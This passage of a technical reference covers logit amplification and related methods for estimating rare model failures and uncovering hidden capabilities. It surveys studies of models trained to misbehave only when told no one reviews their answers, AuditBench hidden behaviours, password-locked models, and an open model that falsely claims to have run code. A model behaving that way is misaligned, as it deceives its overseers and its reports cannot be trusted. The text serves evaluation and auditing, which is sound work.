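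| Function and training step | Failures per 100,000 | Extrapolated / direct | Reweighted / direct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| YAML loading, step 8 | 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| YAML loading, step 9 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Login tokens, step 6 | 110 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 61% |
| Login tokens, step 4 | 1,400 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 82% |
| Encryption, step 7 | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
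| Key size, step 8 | 9 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
| YAML loading, step 6 | 430 | 1.47 | 1.37 | 96% |
| Text patterns, step 10 | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |
| Text patterns, step 8 | 2,900 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 99% |
| Key size, step 6 | 720 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 100% |
| YAML loading, second fine-tune, step 6 | 810 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 100% |

"Extrapolated" is ALE's usual estimate, and "reweighted" is importance sampling on the same batch. The reweighted estimate is closer to the direct count in every row with high coverage, but it can be badly wrong when coverage is low. On the encryption task at step 10, the reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was only 31% too high.

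Reweighting adds up the programs in the batch, so a program that never appears contributes nothing. But extrapolation only needs the overall rate to follow the line. If the missing programs make the same mistake in slightly different code, they probably respond to amplification in a similar way, and the line can still be right. Coverage counts exact programs, so a failure that differs from one in the batch only by a variable name counts as missing. Low coverage therefore doesn't always mean that a whole form of the behaviour fails to respond, which is the situation the commenter described.

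The YAML task is probably an example of this. The task is to convert a YAML file, and the intended failure is to use a loader that can run malicious code hidden in the file. At steps 8 and 9, every failing sample in the direct count used the safe loader and failed only because it didn't catch one type of error. The fine-tuning had trained only the tokens that name the safe loader. Reversing it should make the unsafe loader more common, but there is no obvious reason it would also make error-handling mistakes more common.

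At step 9, the extrapolated rate was eight times too low, as the objection predicts. At step 8 it was nearly right, but this may be a coincidence. Extrapolation predicted about four failures in 50,000 rollouts, and the direct count found five, all of the other kind. If the predicted failures were unsafe-loader failures, the chance of the direct count finding none of them would be only about 1%.

ALE reports both estimates so that a large gap between them can serve as a warning. At step 9, however, both were far too low but differed only by a factor of three, so agreement between them offers limited reassurance. Reading the failures would help more. If nearly all the amplified failures involve the same mistake, the evaluator should report the result as the rate of that mistake, not of failure in general.

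The commenter also suggested getting a guarantee by limiting how much the less safe model can raise each token's probability. If that model can at most double a token's probability, and does so for no more than ten tokens in an answer, it can make any behaviour at most 1,024 times as common. An amplified rate of 10% would then prove that the tested model's rate is at least about 1 in 10,000. This is only a lower limit, and Pernice and Aranguri did not test the method, but the limit would hold whether or not the log rate follows a straight line.

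### Success rates on capability tasks

Pernice and Aranguri expect their method to work for any test that an answer either passes or fails. In principle, it could estimate how often a model succeeds at a task, such as a mathematics problem it solves once in 50,000 attempts. That would show whether the unamplified model can also succeed where the amplified one does, which the RLVR and small-guide experiments left open. Neither Pernice and Aranguri nor Reichherzer's team tried this, and several conditions would have to hold for it to work.

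First, success has to become much more common, and do so steadily, as amplification increases. Safety training changes a model's tendency to fail in a particular way, so reversing it makes that failure more common. But for a hard problem, there may be no pair of models whose difference leads to the solution. In the ThinkLogit experiments, adding half of the guide's difference made the large model worse, but adding all of it made the model better. A line fitted to such a curve would be meaningless, though ALE at least gives no estimate when the slope isn't positive.

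Solutions to hard problems are also long. The CWEval functions had median lengths of 17 to 91 tokens, but a reasoning model may write several thousand. Suppose each token adds independent random variation to an answer's score, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For 50-token answers, the average score of 124 successes would have a standard error of 0.06, so an estimate extrapolated by one step in α would typically be off by about 7%. For 5,000-token answers, the standard error would be 0.6, and the estimate would typically be off by a factor of nearly two for every step.

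Importance sampling would degrade far more. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, these figures imply that even the largest practical batch of 5,000-token answers would be worth less than one useful sample. The results may be better in practice, since Huang and colleagues found that RLVR hardly changes most tokens. Angell and colleagues give a version of their formula for reasoning models but did not test it.

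Lucky guesses also limit this method. On a four-option question, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so there is no rare rate to estimate. The task needs answers that are hard to guess, and the checker has to reject wrong reasoning that ends in the right number. Otherwise the line could describe how often the model guesses correctly.

Amplified samples may also not cover all the ways the original model succeeds. For example, the original model might occasionally solve a problem by checking every case, while the amplified version solves it with algebra. Extrapolating from the algebraic solutions would miss the successes by checking cases and underestimate what the original model can do, which is worse than overestimating it when the capability is dangerous.

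Experience with other estimators of rare success suggests taking this risk seriously. The milestone method, for example, splits a long task into stages, starts an AI agent from a prepared state at each stage, and combines the success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports that two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at all four stages of a task, which led to a reported upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for completing it. But an agent working alone may reach different states from the prepared ones. Højmark et al. (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks. Amplified text could cause a similar problem, since it also puts the model in situations it would rarely reach on its own.

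An evaluator can avoid these doubts by changing the questions instead of the model. Kim and colleagues did this for rare failures in arithmetic. They created about 100,000 versions of each of several word problems and learned which versions the models tended to get wrong. In one problem, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came when one fraction was 2/7. They sampled such versions more often and weighted the results to compensate, which reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156. The same approach might find the few versions of a hard problem that a model can sometimes solve. But it estimates an average over many questions, so it can't replace amplification when the evaluator cares about a particular task.

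Testing the extrapolation methods on capability would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose a few dozen problems that a model solves between once in 100 and once in 10,000 attempts, estimate each rate from amplified samples, and compare it with a direct count from 100,000 rollouts. Even the hardest problems would give about ten successes, enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly a factor of two. It would be important to estimate each problem's rate separately, because the log of the average rate across problems can curve even when the log rate for each problem is a straight line.

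## When an amplified score stops reflecting ability

A high amplified score may come from a real ability of the model under test, but "real" can mean several things. It may mean that:

- the model already succeeds if someone samples it often enough,
- the model would succeed after a little fine-tuning, or
- the model would succeed after much more training of the kind it has already had.

So far, we have counted a behaviour as a capability if the model produces it when sampled often enough. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses a slightly broader idea, "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice within a limited budget. Some of these behaviours appear reliably, and others appear only in many samples. Other behaviours are behind a "barrier" because they require a series of unlikely intermediate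 steps.

Amplification can reveal solutions that the original model would almost never produce. If a solution needs ten steps and the model takes each one with a probability of 5%, it succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. If amplification raises each step to 60%, it succeeds about once in 165. An evaluator would soon see the amplified model succeed but could not practically confirm the ability by sampling the original model. Fine-tuning the original model on a few demonstrations might still bring the solution out, and the ability would then count as real by that test.

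The experiments so far support different meanings:

| Case | Meaning supported | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's medical and backdoor models | sampling | ordinary rollouts showed the same behaviour |
| Goodfire's early OLMo checkpoint | further training | the finished model complied, but the checkpoint never did in 50,000 rollouts |
| DAPO-32B on AIME-24 | sampling, probably | the small α mainly affected tokens the model already used |
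| RELEX | further training | fully trained models reached similar scores |
| ThinkLogit's 32B target | fine-tuning | a version fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions scored higher still |
| LogitTilt | sampling | 11 to 898 ordinary samples matched one tilted sample |
| Reversed suppression | none without further tests | the earlier model could have supplied the answers |

The relevant meaning of "ability" depends on the decision. A company that offers a model only through a chat interface needs to know what users can get by asking repeatedly. A company that publishes the weights also needs to know what fine-tuning would bring out, because anyone can fine-tune them. Forecasts of further training are mainly useful to a developer still training the model.

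### Noise from improbable tokens

Some amplified scores don't reflect ability in any of these senses. One cause is that amplification can promote tokens that both models give almost no probability. Suppose a junk token has a probability of one in a million in the starting model and one in a billion in the reference model. Every other token, including one with a probability of 90%, has the same probability in both.

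| α | Junk token | 90% token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 87% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The junk token is a thousand times more likely in the starting model, so each step in α multiplies its odds by a thousand. It overtakes the 90% token when

α = log(0.9 / 0.000001) / log(1,000) ≈ 1.98

A difference like this can easily be meaningless. Raising a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million takes only a millionth of the probability away from the other tokens, so it barely affects the training loss, and training does little to correct such errors.

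A vocabulary can contain 100,000 or more tokens, and most of them make no sense at any given point in a text. Suppose 100,000 junk tokens share a total probability of 0.01% equally, and the logarithm of (starting probability / reference probability) varies between them according to a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Amplification with strength α then multiplies their total weight by about e^(α²/2). About 1% of 100-token answers would contain a junk token without amplification, compared with 7% at α = 2 and more than half at α = 3. The logarithm of the junk tokens' total weight grows with the square of α, while the log-odds of a useful token grow only in proportion to α, so junk tokens eventually outweigh useful ones as α increases.

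### The plausibility cut-off

Contrastive decoding, the 2022 method that subtracts a small model's logits from a large one's, deals with this problem by removing implausible tokens before sampling. In the terms used here, it keeps a token u only if

starting probability of u ≥ λ × starting probability of the most likely token

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, commonly 0.1. If the most likely token has a probability of 90%, the threshold is 9%, which removes the junk token. If the model is unsure and its most likely token has only 5%, the threshold drops to 0.5%, so more alternatives survive.

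However, the cut-off can also remove the rare token the evaluator is looking for. In the first example, amplification raised the probability of a useful token from 2% to 41% at α = 5. If the most likely token had a probability of 90%, a cut-off with λ = 0.1 would remove the useful token at every α, and the amplified success rate would be zero however strongly training had promoted that token.

This problem is especially serious for reasoning models. Huang and colleagues found that the tokens whose log-probability RLVR raised most were clearly less likely than other tokens, both before and after training. When they used top-p sampling to exclude unlikely tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model's practice solutions during training, performance dropped substantially, even at a mild setting of 0.95. This suggests that rare tokens often matter for learning to solve reasoning problems, though the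 experiment concerned training rather than evaluation.

A much lower cut-off is safer for finding hidden capabilities. With λ = 0.0001, the threshold in the example is about 1 in 11,000, which removes the junk token but keeps the useful one. Evaluators can also try several values of λ. If a high score disappears when λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, it depends on tokens whose probabilities fall between the two thresholds, and evaluators should read the answers that contain them.

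### Incoherent and repetitive text

Once a junk token enters an answer, both models are continuing from text unlike their usual input. The difference between them becomes less meaningful, and more junk is likely to follow. If the benchmark checks a final answer, incoherent text usually fails, so the model can appear to lack an ability it has.

Incoherence can also cause false alarms. If a test counts a phrase wherever it appears, an incoherent model that repeats fragments of its training data may seem to have a hidden behaviour. The average probability of the text under the unamplified model won't necessarily reveal the problem. *BLOOM-WILT* warns about answers that repeat the same statement in a loop, because the statement becomes more probable with each repetition.

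Suppose an answer consists of the same 20-token sentence written ten times, and each token has a probability of 1% the first time and 95% after that. The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities is 86% and the geometric mean is 60%, while ordinary answers in *BLOOM-WILT*'s main experiment had means of about 51% and 28%. By either average, the repetitive answer looks more natural than the ordinary ones. Skapars and Manino also report the lowest token probability for this reason. Counting repeated phrases would be another simple check.

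### Tuning on the test and rewarding the wrong thing

Using the test questions to choose the amplification strength can inflate the score. If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent standard errors of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.3 points better than it is, on average. That is nearly as large as the gain from amplifying DAPO-32B, which Huang and colleagues measured on only 30 AIME questions.

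In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino used a better procedure. They tuned each method on 15 scenarios, then tested it on 100 others. During tuning, they rejected any setting that lowered the text's probability more than 3 points below the baseline's, then chose the remaining setting with the highest behaviour score. Tuning on so few scenarios could lead to a poor choice of setting, but that would only make the method look worse on the other 100.

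The scoring rule can also reward a change unrelated to ability. Suppose a model finds the correct answer to half the questions in a test but puts its answers in the required format only 60% of the time, so it scores 30%. If amplification raises the use of the format to 95%, the score rises to 47.5% even though the model finds no more correct answers. This can easily happen because fine-tuning teaches formats quickly and amplification exaggerates what fine-tuning taught. Scoring the same answers with a more lenient program, or having a person read some of them, would reveal the problem.

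Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. A fine-tune may make a model more likely to choose option C, and at a high α the model may always choose it. If C is correct for 31 of 100 questions, the model scores 31% whatever its ability. If it scored 20% by default, the 11-point gain could look like the recovery of a hidden ability. Asking each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, lowers the score of a model that always chooses C to chance level, 25%.

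### What control models can reveal

These checks require the evaluator to guess what might go wrong. Using a control avoids this guesswork. The control lacks the ability but goes through the same procedure, so any improvement it shows must have another cause.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test without controls can be. The researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different kind of bad behaviour, such as ignoring dangers the user had mentioned or stopping partway through a task. The models misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Each model had a control that received similar training but always behaved well.

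The researchers then tried ten attacks to get the models to reveal their habits, without using the system prompts that triggered the habits. In five attacks, they wrote the beginning of a confession and let the model finish it. In the other five, they gave the model a document, such as a bug report, that described the habit and broke off before explaining it. They sampled 100 completions per attack from each model and used a language model to judge whether each completion acknowledged, described or explained the habit.

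The altered models and the controls produced apparent confessions at indistinguishable rates, even though the controls didn't have the habits. The prompts had already described the behaviour, so any model that continued them fluently was likely to produce something that counted as a confession. An auditor who had tested only the altered models might have taken these confessions as evidence of a hidden habit.

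None of these attacks used logit amplification, so the result doesn't directly measure how often amplification misleads. But LogitTilt also uses a system prompt and the opening words of an answer to describe the behaviour it looks for, and some audits amplify a model's answers to questions that invite a confession. A control is especially important in such cases.

One useful control is to apply amplification to a pair of models known to lack the ability, using the same questions. Such models may be hard to find, but an evaluator can partly make up for this by writing questions with random answers, such as the birthplaces of invented people. If amplification raises the score on those questions above chance, the gain must come from the scoring or from leaked answers.

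The other control is to amplify a fine-tune on an unrelated subject. The same α can have a different effect on each pair of models, so the two amplified models should be matched by their KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose amplifying a chemistry fine-tune raises a chemistry score from 30% to 40%, but amplifying a poetry fine-tune by the same amount raises it to 37%. Most of the gain would then come from something the two fine-tunes share, such as a habit of writing complete answers, and only three points would be specific to the chemistry fine-tune.

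### Fine-tuning only part of a model

Kane and colleagues found that another method distinguished the altered models from their controls. They fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of a bad habit, updating only a random 5% of its parameters. In all five cases, the model that already had the habit learned it faster than its control. The fraction matters because neither model learns anything if too few parameters are updated, and both learn the habit fully if too many are.

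The method also worked on seven models from AuditBench, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For example, the examples for a model trained to be sceptical of AI legislation argued for deploying powerful AI quickly. But the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, so the method may do worse on models whose behaviour is subtler.

The results on an ordinary open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, are harder to interpret. An earlier prompt search had found that the model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. After fine-tuning 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of its fully fine-tuned score for false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, but safety training probably makes it harder to teach a model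 to recommend drugs than to falsely claim it has run code. The difference might therefore have appeared even if the model had never made false claims about code before fine-tuning.

Kane and colleagues did not measure how often their method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The behaviours they studied were ones that all the models could produce, though some models were more inclined to show them. An evaluator who uses partial fine-tuning to confirm a capability, such as solving hard problems, has to know whether the fine-tuning brought the ability out or taught it.

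### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

One clue that a model already had an ability is that very few parameters have to change to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny share of a model with billions.

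A hundred 16-bit parameters hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That seems too little to store a new skill in mathematics or programming, so most of what they recover was probably in the model already. But they could easily store an answer format, so the scoring problems described above apply here too.

Some of the same researchers developed a more formal measure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can have identical scores before fine-tuning, and both can improve afterwards. Their measure, excess description length, estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the training data along the way:

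excess description length = sum over training examples of (loss on the example just before training on it − final average loss on new examples)

Loss here is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, measured in bits. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per question and both end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 training questions. One drops to 0.2 after ten questions, as if it only needed to learn what the test required, so its excess description length is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, with an average excess of 0.9 bits, so its total is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits. The second model had to learn fifty times as much from the data to reach the same final score.

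Training on random answers is a good test of the setup, because nothing the model learns from them helps on new questions, and the measure should be about zero. Donoway and colleagues also recommend scoring only the answer's tokens, because learning the format causes a burst of improvement early in training that has little to do with ability. Their examples are simplified models of learning, and they don't give a number of bits at which eliciting becomes teaching, so an evaluator would have to compare the model with others whose abilities are known.

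### What repeated sampling shows about RLVR

Repeated sampling avoids this difficulty because it doesn't change the model. It also provides the main evidence in the dispute over whether RLVR adds abilities or sharpens existing ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems they solved at least once in k attempts.

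Models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes correct answers more frequent without giving models new ways to reason, and that it narrows the range of problems they can solve.

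With so many attempts, a model can reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems. In the GSM8K arithmetic benchmark, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution had correct reasoning. On AIME-24, five of the six problems they could judge had at least one such solution. Guessing evidently accounts for few of the base model's successes, though the AIME sample is very small.

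The sampling settings may exaggerate the narrowing. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which can remove an unlikely token altogether, as in Goodfire's OLMo experiment. If the correct first step has a probability of 20% in the base model and 10% after RLVR, and a single wrong step has the remaining probability, these settings remove the correct step only from the trained model's samples. Yue and colleagues also varied the temperature, but testing with top-p switched off would be the most direct check.

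*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes their conclusion. It followed problems that the base model had not solved in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during RLVR, while other problems that had been solvable stopped being so. An overall decline can therefore hide real gains. After training only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, the model solved more problems on both benchmarks in 256 attempts than the base model did.

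Luck could still account for some of the newly solved problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Given another 256, it would solve almost a quarter of such problems without further training. The number of problems RLVR made solvable is therefore the number newly solved minus the number of previously unsolved problems that the base model would solve in a second batch.

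According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems that drop out are ones the base model rarely solves. RLVR learns from a limited number of samples, so it may strengthen a wrong approach before the model samples a correct one.

### How amplification can trade one ability for another

Amplifying with a positive α strengthens the losses from RLVR along with the gains. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses this trade-off in a simplified model, where the language model has a fixed list of strategies and chooses one at random for each attempt. Training multiplies the probability of each strategy by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and τ measures the amount of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

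Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any improvement in the average score makes at least one problem harder to solve. In this model, amplifying the choice of strategy replaces τ with (1 + α)τ, which is the same as training for longer. If amplification raises the average score, it therefore also makes at least one problem harder to solve.

Suppose algebra solves 70% of problems and checking every case solves the other 30%, and each strategy always works on its own problems and never on the others. The base model chooses each strategy half the time, and the trained model chooses algebra 90% of the time:

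| | Score with one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 100% |
| Trained model | 66% | 94% |
| Trained model, α = 1 | 69.5% | 75% |
| Trained model, α = 2 | 69.9% | 71% |

Amplification slightly improves the single-attempt score but makes almost a third of the problems nearly unsolvable. An evaluator looking for hidden capabilities would do better to sample the base model 16 times. An amplified score should come with results for each question, since the average can rise even when the model can solve fewer of the problems.

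Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning can't extend what a model can solve. This largely follows from the theorem's assumptions that training only changes the probabilities of strategies already on the list and that their success rates stay fixed. If a long training run teaches a model a new strategy, or makes it better at an old one, the theorem no longer applies.

The dispute remains unsettled. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues, finding that RLVR changed models' outputs without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the outcome depends on the base model, and that RLVR mainly sharpens skills the model already has but may unlock new ones near the limit of its competence. An amplified RLVR gain could therefore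 reflect either a sharpened skill or a new one, and a natural first step for an evaluator is to check the base model's results with many attempts.

### Weighing false alarms against missed capabilities

Most precautions against false alarms make it easier to miss a hidden capability. A strict plausibility cut-off removes rare solutions, and a low α may leave them too rare to see. How strict to be depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do.

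Suppose an evaluator tests a model for 100 dangerous abilities, and the model has five of them hidden. If amplification detects 80% of hidden abilities and gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest, it will flag four real abilities and nine or ten false ones. Only about 30% of the flagged abilities are real, so publishing them all as findings would be a bad mistake. Checking them all might take a few days of extra sampling and fine-tuning, but releasing a model with an unknown dangerous ability would be much worse. It therefore makes sense to search with loose settings, then check whatever is flagged with strict ones.

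A missed ability is harder to catch, because nothing prompts anyone to check for it. The evaluator can estimate how often amplification misses an ability by running the same procedure on models known to hide one, such as password-locked models. If amplification finds the hidden ability in only two of ten such models, finding nothing in a new model is weak evidence that it has no hidden ability. None of the amplification experiments measured detection or false-alarm rates for hidden capabilities, so the 80% and 10% above are only illustrative.

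### Reporting an amplified result

A report that follows these steps would let readers judge most of the problems above:

1. Divide the questions into a tuning set and a held-out set. Fix the scoring rule, the sampling settings and the plausibility cut-off before looking at the held-out questions.
2. On the tuning set, measure the score at many values of α, including 0. Publish the whole curve, with the KL divergence and the share of incoherent or invalid answers at each point.
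3. Choose one α and score the held-out questions once. Publish the results for each question, together with the scores of both unamplified models and, if there is one, of the small guide model, which may have lent its ability to the combination.
4. Run the controls at the same KL divergence. These should include an unrelated fine-tune, a pair of models without the ability, and the starting model at a lower temperature.
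5. Take the questions that only the amplified model solved and sample the unamplified model on them many times. Report the number of attempts, and read the successful solutions to rule out guesses.
6. If sampling finds nothing, fine-tune the unamplified model on a few solutions to other questions and test it again. Do the same to a control model.
7. State whether the evidence concerns what the model does now, what a little fine-tuning brings out, or what further training might produce.

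The KL divergence in step 2 helps reveal noise. When the junk token reached 50% at α = 2, the divergence at that position was 6.2 nats. The useful token in the first example of this reference reached 41% with a divergence of 0.93 nats. A sharp rise in KL divergence without a matching rise in the score suggests that amplification is promoting junk.

Steps 5 and 6 take the most work, but they test the model without amplification. An extrapolated success rate can help estimate how many attempts step 5 is likely to need, provided the measurements were not close to saturation and the amplified samples covered the main ways of succeeding. For step 6, *The Elicitation Game*, which compared elicitation techniques on models with password-protected abilities, supports fine-tuning as the preferred method for trustworthy capability evaluations.

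If an ability appears under amplification but neither sampling nor fine-tuning can reproduce it, the evaluator should report it as unconfirmed. It might be an artifact, or it might be a real ability that more sampling or fine-tuning would reveal. If the ability is dangerous, a developer could reasonably keep extra safeguards in place until someone has done that further testing.
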